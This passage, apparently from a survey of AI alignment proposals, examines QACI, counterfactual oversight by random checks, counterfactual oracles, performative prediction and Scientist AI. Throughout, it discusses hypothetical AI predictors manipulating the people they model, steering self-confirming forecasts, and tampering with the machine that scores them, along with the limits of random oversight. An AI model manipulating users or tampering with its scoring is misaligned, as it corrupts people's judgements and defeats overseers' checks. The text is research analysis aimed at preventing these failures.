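where $w_h$ is the weight of location $h$ and $u_h$ is the scoring rule that the AI would obtain there. Suppose the correct locations have 70% of the weight and give the best action 0.9 and the forger's favourite action 0. The forger's locations have the other 30% and give the forger's action 1 and everything else 0. The best action wins by 0.63 to 0.30. But the forger would win with slightly less than half of the weight, 47%, and nobody knows how to estimate how much a forger could get. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule designed to resist threats might work better than an average.

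Distant agents could also try blackmail. In the discussion of *an argument against indirect normativity*, one respondent accepts that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take control of such an AI, but argues that this is not a special reason to reject indirect normativity because many other kinds of AI have the same weakness. The comparison is fair, but a design meant to protect a person's answer from outside influence still needs a solution.

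### The state of the project

QACI is still only a proposal. Leake and Persson's mathematics assumes an AI that is good at finding high-scoring actions but doesn't describe how to build one, which Leake considers too dangerous to publish. The dialogue also lists problems in the published part, including how to protect the imagined interval from someone who launches a dangerous AI during it. Another is whether hostile agents could forge any file, because on one interpretation of quantum physics every possible random file appears in some branch of the universe.

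In comments from around 2024, Leake mentions a simpler successor, QACI2, which would identify the person as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer. Leake considers it superseded by a newer scheme, ESP. On Orthogonal's undated donation page, Leake calls QACI the organisation's main agenda and predicts significant progress within months to years. In the later comments, Leake is more modest about what researchers have done so far. When someone suggested pointing an AI at an informal description of QACI, Leake replied that people had "barely tried" to formalise such goals by hand.

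### Defining values by what people actually conclude

Christiano, by contrast, wrote in *What is paul-boxing?* that later work had mostly superseded his method of modelling the person and that the box had never really been necessary. He still favoured indirect instructions, such as telling an AI to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes.

In a later forum post, he proposed defining value by the conclusions people reach in the real world. He expected this to be safer and easier to implement than using a hypothetical process. The AI would keep people safe, let them deliberate however they wanted and preserve their options until they had decided. It would then do what they asked. The AI would not need to find a file in a model of the universe or guess how someone would behave alone with an infinite computer.

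Real deliberation also gives up isolation, because the AI shares a world with the people whose conclusions define its goal. It has to protect them from other AI systems and will probably help them think. If its goal were "whatever people conclude", it could score best by steering them to a conclusion that was easy to satisfy. Some participants in the discussion therefore still preferred hypothetical deliberation. An AI with a hypothetical goal might misjudge it at first but could correct itself later, because its early mistakes would not have changed the answer, as they could if they changed the people doing the deliberating.

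Christiano's safeguard is a repeated test for tampering. For each short period, such as an hour, the test asks how the person at the start would judge the person they became, and how much of what they valued has been lost. Call this loss $\ell_t$, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a total loss. Eventually, when people understand the situation much better than the original AI did, they give the outcome a final score $S$ between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is the product:

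$$U = S \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \ell_t)$$

Christiano multiplies the scores so that good hours cannot make up for a disastrous one. If the AI replaces someone with an obedient robot, the loss for that hour is 1 and the whole product is 0, however highly the robot rates the result. If the scores were added instead, thousands of later hours with high scores could outweigh that loss.

Kanwal and Tran's test of regret uses Bob's judgment after he has come to believe the conspiracy theories, while Christiano's uses the judgment of the earlier Bob, who would probably see becoming a believer as a serious loss. The earlier Diana might have no such objection to the person she becomes an hour after the AI trainer's nudge. Christiano's test can therefore separate two cases that Carroll and colleagues' numbers could not.

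But the earlier Bob is no longer there to ask, so someone or something has to estimate what he would say. Christiano wanted to avoid defining values by what people would have said in other circumstances, and this estimate brings back a smaller version of that problem.

The estimates would also have to be extremely precise. Over ten years, or about 87,600 hours, losing a millionth of the remaining value each hour would leave 92% of it, while losing a ten-thousandth each hour would leave only 0.02%. A small but consistent bias in the estimates could therefore matter more than anything the people finally decide. Christiano expects many problems with this way of combining the scores.

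A participant in the discussion asked what would stop the AI from making many changes, each too small to notice, that together corrupted the final judgement. Christiano hoped that the hourly tests would give a score close to zero to any tampering serious enough to do this. For that to work, the people and tools doing the checking must understand everything relevant that the AI understands. If the AI can predict that a certain news story will change someone's politics six months later, the checkers must be able to predict it too. Christiano had no general method for this, and he described it as "the meat of the safety problem".

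## A predictor that consults the person on a small random share of questions

The person in Christiano's 2012 proposal exists only in a simulation. In later posts, he proposed using a real person but giving them much less to do. For example, a company could let a system approve thousands of purchases an hour and ask a manager to judge only a few, picked at random. For the rest, the system would do what it predicted the manager would tell it to do.

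In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano compares this with three familiar arrangements, in which a machine acts unsupervised, waits for a person's instructions, or acts while a person watches and steps in when necessary. In his fourth arrangement, the system tosses a biased coin before each decision, which comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, or about ten times in a million decisions. If it comes up heads, the system consults the person, who can reply long afterwards. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted.

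The coin lets us estimate how well the system predicts the manager's answers about purchases the manager never sees. If the system cannot predict the coin, the purchases the manager does see are a fair sample of all purchases, so we can measure the system's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the manager's answers on that sample.

The person can also spend hours on a decision that the machine made in a second. A committee or an electorate could take the person's place. How often the system must consult them depends on how well it understands people. A system that understands people well can guess from "Please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes. A weaker system would need regular answers. People who rarely judge cases will forget how, but one person could stay in practice by overseeing thousands of machines.

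Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure would be either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made too. On value questions, the person could make many such mistakes.

### Considered judgement

*Implementing our considered judgment* also lets the person use the predictor while they think. Hard questions often depend on easier ones. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination, so someone with reliable answers about each could estimate the flight time better.

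Christiano imagines that the person has a few days, a computer and a function $J$, which returns an answer to any question they type in. Let $R[J](Q)$ be the answer they finally give to question $Q$. Then $J$ reflects their considered judgement if

$$J = R[J]$$

$J$ gives the answers that the person would reach after days of thinking with $J$'s help, so more thinking of this kind would not change them. This makes $J$ a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if $J$ can give random answers. The randomness matters because a contrarian might ask $J$ the same question and then say the opposite. If $J$ always gives the same answer, the contrarian always gives the other one. But if $J$ says yes half the time, so does the contrarian, and their probabilities match.

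For example, this could make a mediocre chess player's considered judgement about chess perfect. To find out whether White can win from some position, the player asks $J$ about the position after each move White could make. If White can win from any of those, White can win from the original one. The player can recognise checkmate without help, so the answers are correct for finished games, then for positions one move earlier, and so on back through the game.

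Value questions may have nothing that settles the answer the way checkmate settles a chess game. Christiano also admits that a four-year-old's considered judgement about economics would be no better than their first reaction, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. He thinks adults may be different, since they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?", but he doesn't claim to have shown this.

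### Building J from a log

Christiano assumes a very good predictor, $\text{Predict}$, which reads a series of records and outputs a likely next one. The log $L$ contains questions, each followed by the person's answer. To answer $Q$, the program adds it to the end of the log and predicts what comes next:

$$J(Q) = \text{Predict}(L + Q)$$

For 99% of questions, nothing else happens. For the other 1%, the first version of the scheme adds a round of training:

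1. $J$ answers the user's question as usual.
2. The program generates a random question $Q$.
3. The person spends a few days on $Q$, calling $J$ as often as they like, and gives the answer $R[J](Q)$.
4. The program adds $Q$ and this answer to the log.

In the log, $R[J](Q)$ always follows $Q$, so if the predictor makes no mistakes, $J(Q)$ must equal $R[J](Q)$. This fixed point is the definition of considered judgement, and nobody has to search for it separately.

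But a real predictor makes mistakes, and its accuracy on random questions can hide the mistakes that matter. A random string of characters is nearly always gibberish. If one in 100,000 makes sense, a predictor could get every meaningful question wrong and still be right 99.999% of the time. It would then fail users every time, because they ask only meaningful questions. A person who has seen only gibberish may also suspect a trick when they suddenly receive a clear question about scientific method, and this would happen too rarely for anyone to learn how they would respond. The person who opens the file in QACI is in a similar position.

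Christiano's repair is to train the predictor on the kinds of question that $J$ really has to answer. The log now has two kinds of entry. A 0 marks a question with its answer, and a 1 marks a question on its own. The 1% of cases become:

1. $J$ answers the user's question by predicting what follows a 0 and that question.
2. The predictor generates a training question $Q$ by predicting what follows a 1.
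3. The person answers $Q$ with $J$'s help.
4. The program picks a question $Q^*$ at random from those $J$ answered in steps 1 and 3. It then tosses a fair coin and adds either $Q$ with the person's answer, marked 0, or $Q^*$ alone, marked 1.

The predictor uses the entries marked 1 to learn what people ask. If it learns this well, the training questions will have the same mix as the questions put to $J$, including those the person asks while thinking.

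Users' questions may be a small part of that mix. If the person calls $J$ 49 times in each round, only one question in 50 comes from a user. Out of 10,000 questions from users, about 100 would start a training round, and the person would answer the kind of question that users ask in only about two of those rounds. The predictor generates the question that the person answers, so the person never answers a kind of question that the predictor never generates. In the counterfactual loop, by contrast, the coin can pick any real decision.

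### What random checks guarantee

Developers usually train a model on examples that people have labelled and then release it. The model may fail later because the world has changed or because it learned a pattern that held only in the training examples. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes to keep training the model on a random sample of the cases it meets in use. The program chooses which cases to send to the person only after the model has answered them. If the model cannot predict which cases will be checked, it cannot save its good behavior for those cases. Good results on the checked cases are therefore evidence of good results on the others.

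Random checks would help with some of the failures described earlier. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot harmed a vulnerable 2% of users, and standard tests missed it. A random 1% sample of 100,000 real conversations would include about 20 with vulnerable users. Someone other than the user would have to check them, because the vulnerable users liked the harmful replies.

Random checks can easily miss rare dangers. If a dangerous kind of question comes up ten times and the program checks 1% of cases, the chance that it checks none of the ten is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. That kind of question would have to come up about 300 times before the chance of at least one check reached 95%, or about 300,000 times at the 0.001% rate in Christiano's example. If the person checks 10,000 answers out of a million and finds nothing wrong, as many as 300 of the rest could still plausibly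 be wrong. And since the person may reply long after the system has acted, a check can reveal a disaster too late to prevent it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses a similar problem in safety testing, where the inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour may be too rare for testers to find. The center wants to estimate how likely a testing process is to produce such an input without having to find one. A reliable method of this kind would fill the main gap in random checks, which can miss rare but serious errors.

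### Answers that reproduce themselves

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the person's own answers are good, and considered judgement lets the predictor change them, because the person reads $J$'s answers while forming the ones that go into the log. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists as an essential condition that the predictor have no causal influence on the answers used to train it. Considered judgement breaks this condition by design. Some later proposals enforce the condition by hiding the output from everyone during scored episodes.

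Christiano describes the worst case as a virus, $V$, an answer that causes anyone who reads it to answer $V$ too. If $J$ always returns $V$, the person always writes $V$, so $J = R[J]$. By the definition, $V$ is then the person's considered judgement about everything. The predictor is also perfectly accurate, with zero log loss.

A harmful answer could spread even if it doesn't influence the person every time. Suppose the person reads ten of $J$'s answers for each question, and each one that contains a certain bad argument has a 20% chance of passing it on to the person's own answer. If 1% of $J$'s answers contain the argument, about 2% of the person's will. Once $J$ has learned to match those, about 4% of the person's next answers will contain it, and the share keeps growing until it reaches about 84%. If the chance of passing it on were 5%, the argument would die out, because each copy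 would produce only half a new copy on average.

A sensible-looking way of searching for answers, which Christiano calls dangerous, could have the same effect. A person might think of the best plan they can, ask $J$ for the best plan, and switch if $J$'s looks better. If $J$ ever suggests a harmful plan that is more persuasive than all the others, the person adopts it and the log records it. From then on, the log supports predicting that plan.

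As with Delphi+, none of this requires an incentive to influence the person, though developers could create one by selecting predictors for accuracy over many rounds.

People do adopt a model's suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of about 200 quotations, while another group who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The suggestions also made annotators more confident in their answers, so a person's confidence would be a poor sign of whether $J$ had misled them. The researchers did not retrain the model on the new labels, so they observed only the first step of the cycle. They suggest that showing the model's confidence, or several alternative labels, might reduce the effect, and $J$ could do the same.

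Christiano doubts that a virus would take over completely. People can answer some questions without help, and there may be no text with that much power over a reader. The person could also ask $J$ before each step whether it might introduce an error, and before reading an answer whether reading it might mislead them. They could repeat important checks in different ways and split the work into small pieces. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, which works if the error correction removes more errors than it adds. In the example above, the checks would have to cut the chance of passing on the argument from 20% to below 10%.

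However, $J$ also answers the checking questions. If it has learned to classify the bad argument as safe to read, querying it again will not help. Christiano's fallback is to use only questions that lead to simpler ones, and eventually to ones the person can answer alone, as in chess. No answer can then depend on itself, but many value questions may not break down this way.

### Would the person behave the same way?

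In a later exchange, Christiano considered an AI that works safely when it consults people at every step. He argued that if developers replaced most of the consultations with predictions, the new system would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or the original would have failed too. He also made the stronger claim that if the person behaves sensibly and the original is safe, a catastrophic failure would require an obviously and badly wrong prediction.

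The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the first claim only if people would behave the same way in both systems. Someone consulted on the hundredth question was not asked the previous 99, because the system predicted their answers. For example, a manager who first hears of a building project at step 100 might be horrified by it, or might approve it because it is nearly finished. That answer could be quite different from the one they would have given if they had approved each step and remembered why. A manager consulted this late would also have to rely on a summary, and if the system wrote it, the system could affect their answer without showing them a prediction.

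Yudkowsky also worried that small errors could add up. Suppose that in each round of instructions, there is a 1% chance that the person would make an important objection. In every round, the most likely answer is no objection. But over 100 independent rounds, a real person would object at least once 63% of the time, while a system that always used the most likely answer would never predict an objection. Christiano's $\text{Predict}$ function avoids this particular error because it randomly samples from the likely answers instead of always choosing the most likely one.

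In other cases, the person becomes more likely to object the longer they have kept quiet. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would predict the objection by round 100. But Yudkowsky thought a less complete predictor might miss it, and that there might be a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final round.

Yudkowsky questioned the stronger claim with an example about barrels. A person looks into nine barrels of red balls and says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI cannot see inside and predicts "red" again. The error is obvious to the person, although the prediction was reasonable given the AI's data. A new moral question could likewise differ from earlier ones in a way that people would notice at once but the recorded answers do not show. He sees this as the reason to keep people involved.

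Earlier in the exchange, Christiano argued that most wrong predictions about people would be harmless. A system doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to predict that they would not give instructions that lead to their own deaths. It could also learn to recognise instructions that have even a 1% chance of provoking a strong objection. This is a good argument about blatant harms, but it is less convincing for the gradual decline that Yudkowsky went on to describe, in which no single step has to provoke an objection.

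### Asking when the models disagree

A random coin spends most of the person's time on questions that the system could already answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that asks when it is unsure what the person would do. It keeps many possible models of the person and gives each a probability based on the person's past choices. It ignores models whose probability is too low, with a threshold set by a number $\alpha$. For each action $a$, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining model $m$ gives to that action, and it asks the person with whatever probability is left over:

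$$p(a) = \min_{m}\, m(a), \qquad p(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

For example, one model might predict a 60% chance that a manager will approve a purchase and a 40% chance that they will refuse it, while another predicts 90% and 10%. The system approves with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks the manager with probability 30%. If both models predict the same probabilities, the system doesn't ask the manager.

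Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian options, and leaves if the recommendations clearly stop fitting. The system started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it consulted the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a restaurant on about three-eighths of those steps, so the system consulted the agent on roughly 4% of requests.

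If a dangerous kind of question comes up only ten times and this system's models disagree about the answer, the system is more likely to ask the person about it than one that consults them on a random 1% of questions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system consults the person less often over time. They also prove an upper limit on the probability that the system causes an event the person would almost never have caused, but this limit falls only slowly as the person becomes less likely to cause the event.

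These results assume that one of the models describes the person exactly, which the researchers consider unrealistic in many settings. The designers must also choose $\alpha$ well, which requires estimating the correct model's initial probability. The limit on rare events also assumes that the person and their surroundings respond to an action in the same way whether the system or the person chose it, but Yudkowsky objects that people may respond differently.

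### Predicting slow judgements

All these designs need a predictor of what someone would say after careful thought, but a single example of such thought could take five hours of research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments* by Ought, a research organisation. Ought therefore worked with researchers at Oxford on predicting slow judgements from a few slow examples and many quick ones. Evans's slides about the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe the aim as an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after a slow judgement.

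For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged how likely a numerical comparison was to be true, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged how likely a politician's statement was to be true, and could search the web. They gave a first answer within 15 or 30 seconds, depending on the task, and could then revise their answer twice. The final stage allowed another three minutes for comparisons and six for political statements.

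The researchers then tried to predict the final answers. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that modelled each person and question | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Typical response, given whether the claim was true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

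The regression ignored who was answering but did better than the neural network that considered it. When the researchers removed the slow answers from most of the training data, the regression's error rose only to 0.114 for comparisons and 0.127 for political statements. Quick answers were therefore useful for training, at least for comparisons. For political statements, even training on the full data hardly improved on predicting 50% every time.

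Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. Slow answers differed less from quick ones than they had hoped. Half of the people answered five questions or fewer in each task, so real differences between people were hard to separate from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of the time to learn from the wording. The questions were also factual. The researchers did ask scientists how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, which is closer to a value question, but they got too few answers.

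Today's language models have much of the general knowledge that those models lacked, but they may still be poor at simulating how people change their minds. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) gave language-model agents different personalities and had them discuss decisions in groups. The agents rarely changed their positions, even after acknowledging the others' arguments, and discussion tended to strengthen their initial views. A predictor that simulated someone's deliberation this way might output that person's first reaction with extra confidence.

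The quick answers can also be misleading. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites psychological research showing that immediate judgements rely on cues such as a text's fluency, while later ones can take the outcome into account. It argues that ratings collected straight after a chatbot's reply may therefore not reflect what the user thinks after acting on it. A log meant to capture considered judgement would need to include some answers given later.

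*AI safety via market making* proposes defining a person's considered answer by the arguments they have heard instead of the time they have spent on the question. One model predicts what the person will think at the end of a discussion. A second looks for the argument that would move them furthest from that prediction, and the first then predicts again. If the prediction stops changing, the second model has found no argument that would change the person's mind. But the second model is rewarded for changing the person's mind, whether its argument is sound or misleading.

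## Oracles scored only on answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. People act on its answers, so an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could do well by choosing a self-fulfilling one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

### How erasure works

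The oracle first gives an answer, $o$, and a random device then decides what happens to it. In most cases, people read the answer, but only after the designers have shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. In the remaining cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure events, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome, $F$, and compares the two. The reward is

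$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they really expect. One example is $-(F-o)^2$, the squared error with a minus sign so that higher is better.

An erased answer cannot affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by reporting $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer. It has to answer before the device determines whether the answer will be erased, so anyone who reads the answer sees that same number.

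Suppose Maria will rate a proposed congestion charge from 0 to 10. If she sees no prediction, her rating will average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The oracle could predict 4, which would leave her rating unchanged, or it could predict 9 so persuasively that her rating would average 9, with a standard deviation of 1. If the designers scored answers that Maria had read, the expected squared error would be 4 for predicting 4 and 1 for predicting 9, so the oracle would persuade her. With erasure, she never sees a scored prediction. The expected squared error is then still 4 for predicting 4 but 29 (5² + 2²) for predicting 9, so the oracle predicts 4.

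Used as a preference predictor, the oracle predicts what a person would say if they never saw the prediction. For anyone who reads the prediction, that answer is counterfactual. But unlike the counterfactual answers in QACI or Christiano's 2012 proposal, this kind of answer has real examples for the oracle to learn from, because some people answer without seeing a prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on them fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 6 without a prediction, it learned to predict 6, and publishing that raised the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have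 come true, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) showed that the design also works without a reward. Designers can send a special message to a program that predicts the next item in a series whenever an erasure happens, and have the program always predict as though it had just received that message. They can also compare this forecast with the one the program makes without the message. If it forecasts a rating of 4 with the message and 7 without it, the prediction may sway Maria.

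### Training on randomly hidden cases

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai argues that the design is a familiar kind of machine learning. An erasure means that the program has picked that case for training. As in Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the oracle keeps learning from a random sample of the cases it handles in use, and the oracle must not be able to influence the correct answers.

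Dai thinks calling such an oracle safe is wrong or misleading. The oracle may perform badly while it adjusts to a change in the world. It may predict that a hostile group will seize control of its training data, and give answers that this group would reward. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than a good score on the current question.

That last problem matters for a preference predictor because the same person answers many questions. Erasure hides today's prediction from Maria, but she has read last month's predictions. If those made her opinions more uniform, today's hidden prediction will be more accurate. Whether the predictor learns to exploit this depends on the training method. One participant in the discussion imagined a method that completely scrambles a model whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After a long time, this method will probably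 produce a model whose behaviour helps it succeed later. Christiano replied that most common methods improve performance on each case separately. But an outer loop of selection, as in Krueger and colleagues' forecasting test, would bring the problem back.

### Does this prevent manipulation?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this design prevents manipulation. He argued that it relies on engineers outwitting a system that may be far cleverer than they are and is still searching for any way to get a high score. He wanted an explanation of why manipulation happens and principled reasons to think the design removes the cause.

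Dai replied that an oracle learns to manipulate people when doing so raises its score, and that manipulation can't raise its score if nobody reads the scored answers. Turner answered that this only moves the problem to the automatic scoring system. An oracle that predicts share prices might get its best score by tampering with the machine that checks its predictions. Nobody could catch it by reading the scored answers, because the design forbids reading them.

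Dai thought designers could make tampering much harder by recording the outcome separately and comparing it with the prediction using a very simple formula. Christiano added that ordinary training, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, would not push the model towards tampering. He saw Turner's worry as part of the more general problem that a trained model may end up with goals its developers did not intend.

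Dai then found that this problem was harder than he had thought. A model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to get a good score from the machine behave identically until the second one finds a way to tamper. Even the first model might try to change the outcome to match its prediction. The safe model would have to reduce its error while ignoring its influence on the outcome, and Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". He later added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about its argument that learning from correct answers is safer than learning from rewards.

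*Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on which imagined situation they predict and how the model represents it internally. Researchers have some idea how to implement certain versions, but these are less safe than others that nobody knows how to implement.

Turner's objection is strongest for a system that can make plans about its own training. A model that outputs Maria's expected rating as a number from 0 to 10 has no obvious way to tamper with a stored file, so Dai's explanation seems adequate for it. The incentive to influence her comes from scoring predictions she has read, and erasing the scored predictions before she reads them removes that incentive.

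### Conditions that are hard to meet

The oracle learns what happens after an unread answer only if people still produce the outcome it was asked to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, doctors must still test the treatment, or there will be no result to score the answer against. Similarly, someone must still ask Maria for her rating. If the device erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide only about 100 scored answers.

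The scored cases must also resemble the others. If Maria usually sees a prediction, she can infer from its absence that this answer will count, and she may think harder than usual. The oracle would then learn to predict her unusually careful answers, which might be better than the ones she gives on an ordinary day but would differ from them.

Erasing one oracle's answer may not be enough if people read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first one's prediction may already account for people reading the second one's answer. The same thing can happen by accident if several companies use counterfactual oracles. Suppose two apps predict Maria's opinions and each independently hides 1% of its predictions. In 99% of the cases that the first app scores, Maria has still seen the second app's prediction.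 Each oracle could then learn from answers that the other has influenced. The companies could avoid this by coordinating to hide their predictions at the same times.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. People could then read every real answer. But the system would have to predict what people would have done without reading an answer, with no real erasures to check its predictions against.

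Even when all these conditions hold, a truthful answer can influence its reader. Maria might move towards a truthful prediction of 4, much as people in the recommender experiments moved towards the displayed rating. Sometimes people ask because they want the answer to have an effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its warnings to help prevent those risks. It is less clear whether people should welcome such influence on their answers to value questions.

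### Predictions that people always read

Many predictors are useful only if people see every answer, so developers can score them only on outcomes that the answers may have affected. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". They recommend it for questions whose best answer stays the same once people hear it. They warn against it where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. Whether Maria will approve of the congestion charge could be such a question, because a "yes" might persuade her.

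Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* shows how far a self-confirming prediction can be from what would have happened without it. Before handing over a cheque for £1,000,000, a donor asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect the accurate prediction in either case.

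Armstrong admits that real donors rarely behave like this, and that most outcomes do not depend so heavily on predictions. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may assume that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction true.

A reader objected that a program trained on past events could not discover such predictions, because its data would not contain them. Armstrong replied that ordinary predictions already change people's behaviour a little, so a program might gradually learn to choose the ones that come true.

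Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, questions whether ordinary learning programs choose self-confirming predictions at all. These programs adjust their predictions towards what has just happened. This may lead them to a self-confirming prediction, but their predictions may also cycle or drift without ever settling. He compares this with fashion, where publicity can establish a trend, as it did with neckties in business, or end it by making it too common.

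Armstrong's simulation supports both of them. He made each outcome depend on the announced prediction, and included a narrow range of predictions that represented tricking people and gave no error. One program predicted the average of past outcomes and ignored its own influence. In 69% of runs, it settled on a self-confirming prediction with an average squared error of 16, although another self-confirming prediction had an error of only 1. In the other runs, it got stuck at the lowest number allowed. A second program tested 101 possible predictions, kept the best one, and ended up tricking people. A counterfactual oracle correctly predicted what would happen without its influence. It never tried to trick people, because that doesn't work if nobody reads the prediction.

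### Can a better scoring rule help?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when a forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can. The paper calls a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after people have heard it.

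In their example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability $p$ that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Readers react, and the real probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. But if the AI announces that a bank run is certain, the real probability becomes 94.6% and the expected error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. An AI that aims for the best score will therefore exaggerate, and will make a bank run nearly certain when announcing 10% would have kept the chance at 10%.

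Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this in every case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

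For questions with two possible answers, some scoring rules make the error as small as the designers like, if the designers know how strongly forecasts can affect outcomes. But these rules are impractical because they penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%. Even then, the forecaster would prefer one extreme fixed point to the others. For three or more answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and this limit applies to a preference predictor with Delphi's three classes (good, up to the individual, and bad).

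A more promising approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its effect on the outcome. The repeated retraining described earlier for recommenders does this, because it fits each forecast to outcomes that have already happened. Under suitable conditions, it leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. The procedure does not favour the outcome that is better for the bank's customers.

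### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful predictor that doesn't favor any of the outcomes its predictions could cause. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe this design, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and prove a limited safety result for it.

The first step is to prepare the data so that the system does not just learn to imitate people. Most text enters the dataset as a record of what someone said, so "Torture is wrong" becomes "this person said that torture is wrong". Measurements and mathematical proofs enter as facts. The system then estimates how likely statements are to be true, including statements that would explain why people said what they did. The paper sets out what this preparation must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

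A preference predictor would use this system to predict what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues do not expect the system to settle whether the person is right. They note that philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false, and they do not guarantee that the system would find the moral truth if there is one.

The second step is consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the dataset in advance and never reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens after people use it, so they can't choose the version that scores best with live users. They may still add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, so a person's answers could keep changing as they read predictions from successive versions. With careful records, developers could at least tell which answers came after a prediction.

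Scientist AI can also estimate, for each number it might show Maria, the rating she would then give. If several predictions would each come true once announced, a separate program chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the rule could be to announce the lowest probability. This is better than leaving the choice to a scoring rule or a starting point, but on a value question, whoever writes the rule helps decide what Maria will think.

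The separate program also uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause serious harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. A dangerous predictor is one that would still cause such harm despite this check. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they fit the training data. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny because causing a major disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that $C$ is small because nothing in the training rewards such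 errors. The theorem does not show how small either number is, and it concerns an idealised training process and is not a test of a working system.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls. A more important limit for preference predictors is that the theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A prediction can move one person's moral judgement by a point without either, so even a predictor that meets all of the theorem's conditions could have this effect.

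## Objectives that ignore changes the system makes in the person

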